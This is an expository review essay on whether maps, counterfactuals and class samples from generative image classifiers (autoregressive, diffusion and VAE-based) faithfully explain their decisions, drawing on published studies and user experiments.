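Insertion and deletion scores are difficult to compare across models. Chen and colleagues write that fine-tuning improved explainability, and TMI's insertion score rose from 0.845 to 0.944. But its deletion score got worse, rising from 0.346 to 0.605. Both scores would rise if fine-tuning had strengthened the evidence in many tokens, even if the maps had become no better at ranking those tokens.

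Finally, the tests track the probability of the correct class even when the classifier chose a different one, as the fine-tuned model does for about one image in ten. In those cases, the tests score a method on how well it explains a label that the classifier didn't give. Someone who wants to know why the classifier labeled a modem "laptop" needs the map for "laptop", and the tests don't measure that map's quality.

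### Smoothing

There is another gap between the map and the final decision. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding a little noise to the features of an image before turning them into tokens changed 69% of the tokens, although the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. The estimated likelihoods changed noticeably too. To make classification more stable, they add up the likelihoods of several noisy versions of the image:

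p̃(x|y) = Σ_i p(tokens of noisy version i | y)

Smoothing with ten noisy versions raised accuracy from 83.30% to 88.26% before fine-tuning and from 88.68% to 89.72% after. The full classifier uses the first six grids to narrow 100 classes to ten, the complete likelihood to narrow those to three, and then the smoothed likelihood with three noisy versions to choose the label.

Neither the formula for TMI nor the one for the insertion and deletion tests includes smoothing. A map computed this way explains the unsmoothed ratio, which sometimes favours a different class from the one the classifier chose. The change in accuracy implies that smoothing changed the label of at least 5% of images before fine-tuning and at least 1% after it. If the unsmoothed likelihoods favour "goose" and the smoothed ones favour "heron", the classifier answers "heron", but the contrast between heron and goose adds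 up to evidence for goose.

Applying the formula to the smoothed likelihood wouldn't quite work either, because the logarithm of a sum of likelihoods doesn't split into one term per token. If the classifier averaged the logarithms instead, the split would work. One could compute a map for each noisy version and average the maps position by position, and the averaged values would add up to the ratio behind the decision.

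### Token order

*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) averages logarithms in this way, but over different token orders. Its classifier uses RandAR, which receives each token's position along with the token and can therefore process an image's 256 tokens in any order. In a perfectly consistent model, as in the suppressor example, the order would change how the ratio splits but not its total. In a trained network, the order also changes the total and sometimes the predicted label. The paper shows photographs that the model classifies correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others.

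They therefore draw K random orders π_1, …, π_K, use the same ones for every class, and average:

log p(x|y) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k log p(x | π_k, y)

On ImageNet, one version of the model classified 67.0% of images correctly with a single random order and 76.9% with 20. A version trained only to process images row by row classified 70.1% correctly. A map from a single order therefore explains only one rather unreliable prediction by the model.

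Sudakov and colleagues also mapped how much evidence each token gives for the correct class over a randomly chosen wrong one. With row-by-row order or a single random order, the maps highlight isolated parts of the object. When averaged over 20 orders, they show the shape of the whole object. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that predictions from one order rely more on partial cues, while averaged predictions use broader information about the class.

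For a classifier that averages over 20 orders, the average map is the right one to use because it splits the same score that decides the label. The published maps leave out negative values, so they no longer add up to the ratio. A more complete shape is not in itself evidence that the map is more accurate, because averaging can fill in the shape even if the model uses the same few features every time. In one order, the first tokens to reveal a heron's beak may get most of the credit, and the tokens around them, which are then easy to predict, may get little. In another order, those neighbours may come first and get the credit instead.

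One of the paper's measurements fits this account. Sudakov and colleagues tested how well single tokens identify the class after different numbers of preceding tokens. Accuracy rose until about 70 of the 256 tokens came before, then declined. They hypothesize that about 70 tokens give the model only a general idea of the image, so it still has to predict the details that define the class. For later tokens, the model can rely on neighbours it has already seen. The same patch of a photograph could therefore carry a lot of evidence in one order and little in another. With row-by-row order, the map would always include this effect, because the first 70 tokens always cover a little more than the top four of the 16 rows.

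Shapley values also average over all orders. In the suppressor example, the average over the two orders is −0.8 for x1 and −1.2 for x2, close to the conditional Shapley values. Averaging removes the dependence on an arbitrary order, but we can't use either the average or the conditional Shapley values to predict what would happen if somebody changed only x1.

The model of Chen and colleagues always goes from coarse to fine, so there are no other orders to average over. Its map correctly shows how the unsmoothed score builds up in that order. But a token in the fine grid that shows the heron's beak can get a low score even if the beak was important, because the coarser tokens may already have revealed the beak, and their scores may include its evidence.

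All of these maps work less well when classes are similar. Sudakov and colleagues report that when the classifier confuses two breeds of dog, the maps for both breeds may highlight the same dog and are harder to interpret. Mackowiak and colleagues found the same with a Rottweiler, which was also highlighted in the map for "Appenzeller", another breed. Subtracting one map from the other shows which parts of the dog favour which breed, and by how much. The difference doesn't show whether a bright patch on the head counted because of fur colour, markings or ear shape, since each token or cell gets one score for everything in it.

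## Demonstrations: regenerating one input under different classes

A heatmap can show that a dog's head favours "Rottweiler" over "Appenzeller", but not how the head would have to look to favour "Appenzeller". A generative classifier can show this if it starts from the photograph instead of random noise. It regenerates the photograph once under each class, and the user compares the results.

### Analysis by synthesis

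Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier that labels a handwritten digit by regenerating it. It consists of ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Each has a decoder, a network G_y that turns a short code z into a picture of digit y. The codes follow a standard normal distribution, so decoding a random code gives a class sample. To classify an input, the model instead searches for the code whose picture matches the input best. For each digit it tries 8,000 random codes, then improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score of class y is

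score(x, y) = max over z of [ −‖x − G_y(z)‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z) ]

Here σ sets how much a mismatched pixel lowers the score, and the penalty is larger for unusual codes. Up to a constant, the score is a lower bound on log p(x|y), and the classifier predicts the digit with the highest score. Schott and colleagues call this analysis by synthesis.

The regenerated pictures are part of this decision, because the model compares them with the input to compute the scores. For ordinary test images, the mismatch between picture and input makes up most of the score. It is also a sum over pixels, so it splits. If pixel i has the value x_i in the input, a_i in the best picture under class A and b_i in the best picture under class B, it contributes

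[ (x_i − b_i)² − (x_i − a_i)² ] / 2σ²

in favour of A. Take a handwritten 4 with a gap at the top, where the input is black (0). The best 4 leaves the gap nearly black (0.1), but the best 9 closes it with a bright stroke (0.9). The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, so the pixel counts for "4", and anyone who looks at the two pictures can see why.

Schott and colleagues came close to producing counterfactuals while testing how easy the model was to fool. One of their attacks moves the input in small steps towards its best picture under the most likely other class until the label changes. The median distance moved was 2.7. The smallest change found by any of their attacks had a median of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network. Moving towards the regenerated picture therefore changes the label, but not by the shortest route. For randomly chosen digits, the smallest changes often produced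 an image that a person would also place between two digits, which is some evidence that the model relies on visible strokes.

The model got 99.0% of test digits right, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary network. But in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it got only 54%. Schott and colleagues say that using one autoencoder per class doesn't scale well to more classes or more complex data.

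### One scan under two diagnoses

Diffusion models can handle more complex images. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) used them to classify chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The study took 20,404 X-rays from CheXpert, divided equally between pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and no findings, and 10,212 skin photographs from ISIC, balanced between lesions with and without melanoma. A tenth of each set was kept for testing.

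| Model | Kind | CheXpert accuracy | ISIC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Diffusion | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| DiT-B/4 | Diffusion | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | Diffusion | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Discriminative | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Discriminative | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Swin-B | Discriminative | 86.1% | 95.9% |

Favero and colleagues describe the diffusion classifiers as competitive, which is fair for skin lesions. But on chest X-rays, the U-Net, which produced all the explanation images, scored 7.1 points below ResNet-50.

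To classify an image, the model makes 501 noisy copies of it, each with a random level of noise. From each copy, it predicts the clean image once under each diagnosis, and the diagnosis with the smaller error gets a vote. The diagnosis with the most votes becomes the label. Favero and colleagues found that voting worked better than averaging the errors. They reason that predictions from very noisy images have large and variable errors, which would have too much influence on an average.

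A separate procedure produces the explanations. The model adds noise to the image once, at level 0.5 for chest X-rays and 0.3 for skin photographs, on a scale where 0 is the clean image and 1 is pure noise. It then removes the noise in 256 steps under each diagnosis, with a guidance scale of 7.5. Subtracting one result from the other gives a difference map. In one published example, a melanoma changes colour and intensity until it looks benign. In another, the signs of effusion recede in both lungs. Favero and colleagues write that such images "highlight why they make classification decisions" and could reveal shortcuts.

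This approach has an advantage over most counterfactual methods for images, which use a classifier to steer a separate generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) describes those methods as fragile, because the classifier has to work reliably on noisy images. A diffusion classifier already works on noisy images, and the same network does both the classifying and the regenerating.

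But the evidence for the explanations consists of selected images. Favero and colleagues did test their model's uncertainty estimates. When they excluded the 45% of cases where the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion was least certain, its accuracy on the rest reached 100% for skin lesions and 95% for chest X-rays. They report no comparable test of the difference maps. Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2026) have since published a peer-reviewed version under the same title. Its abstract again describes the classifiers as "intrinsically explainable" but gives no score for the explanations.

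### Noise level: from the input to a class sample

The noise level determines how much of the input survives. The noisy image is

x_t = a·x + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise and b² is the share of noise. When b² is 1, nothing of the input is left, and denoising under a class label produces a class sample (a guided one, if the sampler uses guidance). When b² is 0, there is no noise to remove, and the result is the input itself. At levels in between, a regenerated Birman might keep the pose and the sofa from the photograph but get new markings on its face.

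An ideal diffusion model for the suppressor example lets us calculate this exactly. In that example, x2 measured the noise in x1 (with a variance of 9), and the input (2, 3) got label B from the log-likelihood ratio 2(x1 − x2). The table shows the average result of regenerating this input without guidance.

| Share of noise | Regenerated as A | Regenerated as B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
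| 100% | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 50% | (2.59, 2.17) | (1.90, 2.79) | (0.69, −0.62) |
| 1% | (2.02, 2.98) | (2.00, 3.00) | (0.02, −0.02) |
| 0% | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |

With full noise, the difference is (2, 0), the difference between the average samples of the two classes. It leaves out x2, which the classifier uses to correct x1. As the noise decreases, the difference shrinks and turns towards (2, −2), the classifier's weights. Less noise therefore better shows what the classifier responds to near the input. With too little noise, however, the regenerated input keeps its old label. The version regenerated as A has a ratio of 0.83 at 50% noise, which changes the label to A, but at 1% noise its ratio is −1.91 and the label stays B.

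Starting from the input doesn't guarantee an instance-level explanation, either. In this example, the average difference between the two regenerated versions is the same for every input. At 50% noise, it is (0.69, −0.62) for both (2, 3) and (−1, 0), although the classifier labeled them B on different evidence. Subtracting the input from the version regenerated as A separates them only slightly, giving average changes of (0.59, −0.83) for (2, 3) and (0.69, −0.62) for (−1, 0).

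Real X-rays are not Gaussian, and a map for one patient will follow that patient's ribs and lungs. Each map could therefore look specific to its patient even if the model fitted much the same typical effusion to every chest. To rule this out, one would need to find patients whose labels depend on different evidence and check that their maps differ accordingly.

Favero and colleagues don't report how their maps change at other noise levels, so we can't tell how much the maps depend on the choice of 0.5 and 0.3. Guidance also matters, because in the formula they give, a scale of 7.5 multiplies the effect of the label by 8.5. A feature that barely differs between the diagnoses can therefore change visibly in the picture.

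### Difference maps and the decision

A difference map also shows only how far apart the two regenerated images are, whereas the model chooses between two diagnoses based on which prediction is closer to the input.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 in the X-ray, 0.9 when regenerated with effusion and 0.1 when regenerated without it. The difference is 0.8, so the pixel is bright on the map. But both versions differ from the X-ray by 0.4, so the pixel is evidence for neither diagnosis. Another pixel has the value 0.3 in the X-ray, 0.3 with effusion and 0.5 without it. It is a quarter as bright on the map, but it is evidence for effusion. For skin photographs, Favero and colleagues show the absolute difference, which also hides the direction of the change.

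Difference maps can also misrepresent how much each feature matters. In the artificial dataset of Li and colleagues (2025), before they made the core feature noisier, the shortcut contributed only about a twentieth as much to the log-likelihood ratio as a typical core feature. If an ideal Gaussian model regenerates an input from these data under each class at 50% noise, the core feature differs between the two versions by 1.96 and the shortcut by 1.18. Someone comparing these differences would conclude that the shortcut matters more than half as much as the core feature.

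*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes a similar objection to difference maps in medical imaging: generated counterfactuals are rarely perfect, so the map also contains small changes and artefacts all over the image that hardly affect the prediction. The paper instead uses the counterfactual as the starting point for an attribution method, which follows a path between two images and adds up how strongly the classifier responds to each pixel along the way. When (2, 3) changes to (2.59, 2.17), the ratio rises by 2.83, of which the change in x1 accounts for 1.17 and the change in x2 for 1.66. A change in an irrelevant background pixel would get a score of zero, however large it was.

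If Favero and colleagues had averaged the errors, they could have divided the decision among the pixels without generating any images. Each pixel's share would be the difference between its squared errors under the two diagnoses, averaged over all the noise levels. These shares add up to the estimated log-likelihood ratio. Votes can't be divided this way because each noise level gets one vote, whatever the margin. For example, if effusion wins by 0.01 at two noise levels and loses by 0.10 at a third, it wins the vote but loses on average. One could still replace a region of the X-ray with its regenerated version and count how many of the 501 votes change.

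### What a counterfactual should satisfy

Difference maps are only one way to use the regenerated images. The image regenerated under the other diagnosis may itself be a useful counterfactual, but it has to meet certain conditions. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, give three:

- Closeness: the distance to the original input is at most some threshold δ.
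- Validity: the classifier gives the new input the target label.
- Fidelity: the new input has a probability density of at least ε under the real data distribution.

"Fidelity" here means realism, not faithfulness to the classifier. It distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples, which change the label through alterations that people can't see or interpret. To score it, Vaeth and colleagues estimate how many more bits a generative model needs to describe the new image than the original. The difference should be close to zero for a counterfactual and large for an adversarial example. FID can't score individual images because it compares collections of them.

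In the three-feature example, where label A requires feature 2 or feature 3, counterfactuals distinguish the two inputs that class samples could not tell apart. For both (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), the closest input with label B is (1,0,0), which is also the most common input. The change to (1,0,0) removes feature 2 from (1,1,0) and feature 3 from (1,0,1), and in each case the removed feature is the reason for the original label.

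The thresholds matter, however. If δ allows two changes and ε is low enough, (0,0,0) is also a valid counterfactual for (1,0,1). It would suggest that feature 1 played a part, although it contributes nothing. A regenerated X-ray could similarly differ in the ribs as well as the fluid and still meet all three conditions. Favero and colleagues report no distances and don't say whether their classifier gives the regenerated images the intended label. The labels would be easy to check by running each image through the classifier again.

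Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that researchers focus too much on image quality and on keeping changes small. A realistic change can still flip the label by exploiting a local quirk of the classifier that reveals little about its general behavior. To avoid this, they search for counterfactuals with a smoothed copy of the classifier. They also care more about correctly showing which features the classifier uses than about image quality. In their example, a classifier changes its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair gets darker, but also when the person gets a beard. Someone who saw only the darker hair would miss the shortcut, so their method looks for several different counterfactuals for each input.

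Other researchers have measured at least some of these properties on more than a few chosen images. *DocVCE* (2025) generated counterfactuals for 10,000 randomly selected test images from one collection of scanned documents and 3,500 from two others, and scored them for validity, closeness and realism. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) tested its method on every image the classifier labelled negative, correctly or not. This matches clinical use, where nobody yet knows the true diagnosis. Favero and colleagues instead describe comparing the image regenerated under the true class with the others, which a doctor couldn't do for a new patient.

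In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 generated healthy mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were which. Both kinds often got middling scores. The ratings are a useful check on the generator, but even a realistic healthy image doesn't show which part of the original mammogram led the classifier to its label.

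### Reconstructions compared with prototypes

In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) compared pictures made for one input with pictures made for a class. They studied discriminative networks, which can't regenerate an input by themselves, so they trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations. The decoder can't restore any detail that the layer has discarded.

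Decoding itself also blurs images, so Schneider and Vlachos trained a reference autoencoder of the same design purely to reconstruct images. They attribute a loss of detail to the classifier only if the reference keeps that detail. For handbags, both reconstructions lost the fine texture, but only the one from the classifier lost the shades of grey. They conclude that the classifier didn't rely on those shades. In another case, the network mistook a 9 for a 7, and reconstructions from successive layers show the loop of the 9 gradually opening. A class sample of a 7 couldn't show this, because it isn't generated from this particular 9.

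Schneider and Vlachos then compared their reconstructions with 15 prototypes from a network that learns prototypes and classifies with them. Both left out textures and stripes, and they found that both gave similar insights into the classifier's general behaviour. But the prototypes weren't typical members of their classes. A prototype of a 7 had several unusual small marks, and one of a handbag had a shorter handle than most of the roughly 100 handbags they inspected. The network also combines prototypes, so a red pullover might get its label partly from a black pullover and partly from a red T-shirt. A single prototype would explain that decision poorly, whereas the reconstruction at least starts from the red pullover. They based this comparison on a small number of pictures.

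In their measurements, the reconstruction error was 5.4 before training, when the classifier was right only 10% of the time, and 6.1 after training had raised accuracy to 90%. The untrained network therefore preserved more of the input, although it had learned nothing about clothes. A recognisable detail that survives in the reconstruction is still available at that layer, but later layers may ignore it. Schneider and Vlachos also point out that the comparison, like a difference map, shows differences in pixel values, not relevance.

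### Tests against a known cause

The most direct way to check such images is to use a classifier when researchers already know which features it relies on. Vaeth and colleagues released SportBalls, a set of artificial images designed to make the correct explanation obvious. Bender and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with known underlying variables. In another experiment, they used counterfactuals to find and reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, which improved its accuracy. This is good evidence that the counterfactuals revealed something the model used, at least across many images.

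*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) has a benchmark with two known features, but scores fidelity indirectly, by counting how many of the label changes also occur in a second classifier. This filters out changes that exploit noise in one network's weights. But if only the original classifier relies on a shortcut, a counterfactual that correctly exposes the shortcut would fail the test.

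One can also edit only the suspected cause of a prediction. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* uses diffusion models this way to detect shortcuts in two chest X-ray datasets, a skin lesion dataset and CelebA. For example, a pacemaker can be removed from an X-ray without changing the signs of disease. If the prediction changes, the classifier was using the pacemaker.

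These methods explain classifiers that are separate from the image generator, but the same test would work for a diffusion classifier. Before training, researchers could add a small marker to most X-rays with effusion. They would then take an X-ray with both fluid and a marker, remove each in turn, and count how many of the 501 votes changed. If removing the fluid changed 200 votes and removing the marker changed five, a difference map that showed both as equally bright would be misleading.

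## Experiments with people: whether examples of a class help them understand a decision

A picture explains a decision to people only if they draw the right conclusion from it. Removing the fluid or the marker from an X-ray, by contrast, would show what a diffusion classifier relied on even if nobody looked at its pictures. Class samples might still help people despite the independence argument, because a viewer could compare them with the photograph and work out what mattered. Several experiments have tested how much people learn about a model from examples. None of them used class samples from the classifier that participants had to judge, so their results apply here only by analogy.

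### Three things an experiment can measure

An experiment can measure whether people understand a class, for example by showing them sampled Birmans and then asking them to sort new cats into Birmans and others. It can also measure whether they can predict which label the classifier will give a new photograph, or whether they can identify which features of one photograph led to its label. Only the last of these directly tests whether samples explain an individual prediction.

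People can predict a classifier's outputs well without knowing anything about how it produces them. Most of us could predict the labels of an accurate cat-and-dog classifier without any explanation, by naming the animal in each picture. We would be right even if the classifier relied on sofas to recognise cats, as long as every cat in the test was on one.

Many experiments only ask people how well they think they understand the system. This is much easier than measuring any of the three, but people can misjudge their own understanding.

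### Examples of the intended class

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to guess it. After the guess, the site showed some users drawings from the network's training data. Normative explanations were other drawings of the intended object, such as avocados. Comparative explanations were drawings of different objects, such as pears or potatoes, that looked similar to the user's drawing. The users rated how well they understood the system and how capable they thought it was.

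When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve these opinions. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) report in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that the explanations made no difference when the network guessed correctly.

Normative examples are the closest thing in this experiment to class samples. But if the network mistakes an avocado for a pear, the normative examples are avocados, whereas a generative classifier that drew samples for its own label would produce pears. The result therefore applies to examples of a class that the network did not choose, shown to users who already knew the right answer. Delaney and colleagues and *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-experts, both describe the normative examples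 as similar to the user's drawing. If so, the choice of examples depended partly on the input, unlike the choice of class samples.

The examples might still have helped users understand a particular failure. Someone who draws an avocado as a plain oval and then sees avocados that all have a round stone in the middle would probably conclude that the network failed because the stone was missing. The user would have reached this instance-level explanation by comparing class-level examples with the drawing. But it could be wrong, because the shape of the outline might have caused the failure. Users' ratings don't show whether they found the real reason or a plausible but wrong one.

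The weaker result for comparative examples is more surprising, because a classifier chooses a label over its rivals, and a pear that looks like the user's avocado at least shows why "pear" was a serious rival. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised people. Delaney and colleagues mention another possible reason: users could see drawings from as many as three other classes. If exposed limitations were the reason, the lower rating doesn't mean the explanation failed, because someone who finds out that the network confuses avocados with potatoes has learned something true and should think less of the network.

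Microsoft's design guidance on example-based explanations lists this experiment among its references. According to the guidance, examples let users quickly understand a system's reasoning, which lets them predict its behaviour. The QuickDraw results suggest only that examples make users feel they understand the system, and the experiment didn't test whether users could predict what it would do.

### Prototypes from a generative model

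*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) tested what people had learned. Its generative model sorts data into clusters without using labels, and describes each cluster by a prototype, which is a real observation, and by its defining features. In a collection of recipes, for example, the model found a chili cluster. The prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe", and the defining ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

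Kim and colleagues showed 24 participants 16 recipes each, as bare lists of ingredients, and asked them to assign each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half of the questions, participants saw the ingredients of a prototype recipe for each cluster. For the other half, they saw each cluster's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model. The lists were equally long in both conditions, and the researchers reran LDA until its clusters were recognisable. Participants got 85.9% of answers right with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA, and took about the same time in both conditions.

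This is good evidence that a coherent example can convey a cluster better than a list of common features, although the sample was small. The experiment measures understanding of the class, and it comes close to measuring whether people can predict the models' assignments, because both models had assigned every recipe to the cluster that counted as correct. But anyone who cooks could recognise a chili without knowing which ingredients the model relied on. Participants never had to say why a recipe belonged to a cluster, and they didn't see the model's lists of defining ingredients, which are the closest thing to a reason for its assignments.

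Random samples might do worse than these prototypes. The model chose each prototype as the observation that best represented its cluster, whereas a sampled recipe could contain several odd ingredients. Several samples would give a better idea of how chilis vary, but we can't tell from the experiment whether that would help.

The participants reported no significant preference for either kind of description. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that people hadn't noticed how much better they did with prototypes. On QuickDraw, by contrast, people's opinions of the system improved without any evidence that they knew more. Together, these results make it hard to accept ratings of understanding as a substitute for a test.

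### Synthetic and natural images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could predict the response of a small part of a network. Participants saw images that strongly activated one feature map, a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions in an image. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Some of the example images were photographs, and others were synthetic, made by the same general method as the class pictures of Simonyan and colleagues.

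In an experiment with ten participants, accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and almost 50%, the level of guessing, with no examples. When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and more often highly confident. A second experiment with 23 participants varied the number of examples and whether they included images that activated the feature map only weakly. Experts in neural networks did no better than other people.

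| Examples shown | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The better results in the bottom row suggest that class samples would be more useful alongside samples from a rival class. They also qualify the QuickDraw finding that examples from other classes did less to improve people's opinions of the system, since such examples might still improve people's performance.

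Photographs may not have the same 10-point advantage over class samples. Images made to maximise a unit's response often look strange, whereas a good diffusion model can produce samples that look like photographs. A fair test of class samples would still have to compare them with real photographs of the class, because if the photographs work just as well, generating samples adds nothing for the viewer.

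Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite ends of the feature map's range of responses. They warn that the results may not hold for less extreme images. This matters because people often want a decision explained when the evidence is nearly balanced. A feature map is also only one of many that contribute to a label, so someone who can predict its response may still be unable to predict the label, let alone explain it.

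### Examples compared with counterfactuals

The experiment in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest of these to showing people images from the classifier itself. Its network is invertible, like a normalizing flow, and a linear layer with weights w computes the classification score from the code z. Adding αw to the code raises the score by α‖w‖², and running the network backwards from the new code produces a counterfactual. The same network therefore classifies images and generates the counterfactuals. However, it isn't strictly a generative classifier, because its label comes from the linear layer rather than from Bayes' rule.

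The network distinguishes two invented animals built from blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has it moved outwards. When the legs are in a narrow range between the two, their position does not indicate the class, but a Peeky is more likely to be blue and a Stretchy red. The shape of the blocks is also correlated with the class, but only when the legs already make the class clear. Background and posture are independent of the class.

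Sixt and colleagues generated the images themselves, so they could change one attribute at a time and see how the network responded. Changing the position of the legs flipped the label in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for the shape of the blocks and 2.6% for the background. They therefore knew which attributes mattered to the network and didn't have to assume that it had learned everything they had put into the data.

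The experiment had 240 online participants, assigned at random to one of three groups. One group saw counterfactuals, and another saw "concepts", which are sets of images with highlighted regions. The baseline group saw 50 ordinary images in five columns, sorted by the network's predictions from very certain Peekies to very certain Stretchies. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system. The table shows the share of correct answers for the baseline and the counterfactuals, after exclusions for misunderstood instructions and similar problems.

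| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted examples | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Shape of blocks | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Overall | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted examples was not significant. The concepts group got only about 32% right, which is worse than guessing.

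Sorted examples therefore did well overall, but participants who saw them often missed that colour mattered. An earlier experiment with the same display found this too, with 49% correct for colour and 86% for legs. Many people expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, so they dismissed colour after seeing just one blue Stretchy. Class samples would probably cause the same mistake. They might do even worse, because they wouldn't show the network's certainty about each image, which many participants in the baseline group used in their reasoning.

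Counterfactuals made colour easier to spot but misled some people about the background. The generated images changed the background by an average of only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs, but 21 participants noticed the change and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background was relevant. Small artefacts like these are also a known weakness of difference maps in medical imaging. Sixt and colleagues hadn't registered the comparisons of single attributes in advance, so these are less secure than the overall result.

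This experiment measures how well people identify the features that matter to the network as a whole. The network presumably labels a Peeky with its legs far inwards by its legs, and a blue one with its legs exactly in the middle mostly by its colour. "Legs and colour are relevant" is a correct answer about the network, but it doesn't identify which attribute decided either label.

### Identifying what decided one case

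At least one experiment has measured how well people identify the decisive feature in a system's individual decisions. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that people who saw examples did worse at this than people who saw rules. Both kinds of explanation were contrastive, meaning they explained why the system gave one answer instead of another.

Delaney and colleagues summarise what is probably the same experiment, with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes about insulin. With example-based explanations, participants were no better at predicting the right answer in new cases than with no explanation. This fits the mathematical argument, since a rule states the decisive feature, while an example shows all the features and the user has to find the decisive one. However, the app's advice was based on a few named quantities. With photographs, it would be harder both to write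 a rule and to find the decisive feature in an example.

People who have to find the feature themselves may choose the one they would have used. For example, Poché and colleagues note that if two objects are both red and round, a viewer may think a model grouped them by colour when it relied on shape. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto propose that people generally assume an AI shares their beliefs, and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. On this account, someone who recognises Birmans by their faces would conclude from sampled Birmans that the classifier does too, even if it relies on the coat.

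In their own experiment, Delaney and colleagues studied how people explain a classifier's errors. They gave 42 participants handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, such as a 5 labelled "3", and asked them to edit the image so that the network would label it correctly. The participants made larger changes than many counterfactual algorithms, which look for the smallest change that flips the label. Their changes brought the digit closer to a prototype of the correct class.

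This is some evidence that people find class-like images natural as explanations, but it does not show that such images are faithful to the classifier. The participants didn't know which strokes the network responded to, so drawing a better 5 was a sensible strategy whatever the network had learned.

Counterfactuals tied to one input haven't been a reliable improvement either. In another experiment that Delaney and colleagues review, counterfactuals helped people predict the decisions of an app that gave advice on drink-driving. But in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan applications, participants who saw counterfactuals rated their understanding of the explanations significantly lower than those who saw explanations based on features. Eleven participants nevertheless called the example-based explanations easy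 to understand and a quick way to compare applications. These are again opinions, so they show that people find examples easy, but not that people learn the right thing from them.

Michelessa, Zhao and Lim (2026) developed SketchXplain, which draws a simplified sketch to explain how a model recognised a facial expression. They argue that explanations should be selective, and they use saliency maps to choose what the sketch includes. A class sample, by contrast, includes every detail, whether or not it mattered to the decision.

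The invented animals of Sixt and colleagues would suit a direct test. Researchers could train a generative classifier on them and show participants one animal with its label. Some participants would also see class samples, while others would see real images of the class, a map of the evidence or no explanation. All participants would say which attribute decided the label, and the researchers could check their answers by changing each attribute of that animal separately. Blue animals with their legs in the middle would be the most informative cases. Class samples would draw attention to the legs, which separate most members of the two classes. If the mathematical argument is right, participants who see the samples would therefore often give the wrong reason.

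### Trust without understanding

A realistic picture of a Birman next to the label "Birman" may make the label more convincing, whatever the classifier based it on. Several results suggest that examples can have this effect. On QuickDraw, people who saw examples thought more highly of a network that had just failed to recognise their drawing. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 participants, in which people who saw explanations by example judged a classifier's errors to be more correct. In the insulin experiment, people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong, although the explanations had not improved their knowledge. Poché and colleagues, summarising other user studies, describe similar examples as generally more "convincing" than other explanations, which does not mean that they are more informative.

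The finding about errors can be read more favourably. If a badly written 5 looks like several 3s in the training data, seeing those 3s might help someone understand why the network made the mistake. A rating of "more correct" could then mean "more understandable". We can't tell from the rating which meaning people intended, but a user who has to decide whether to accept the label needs to know that it is wrong.

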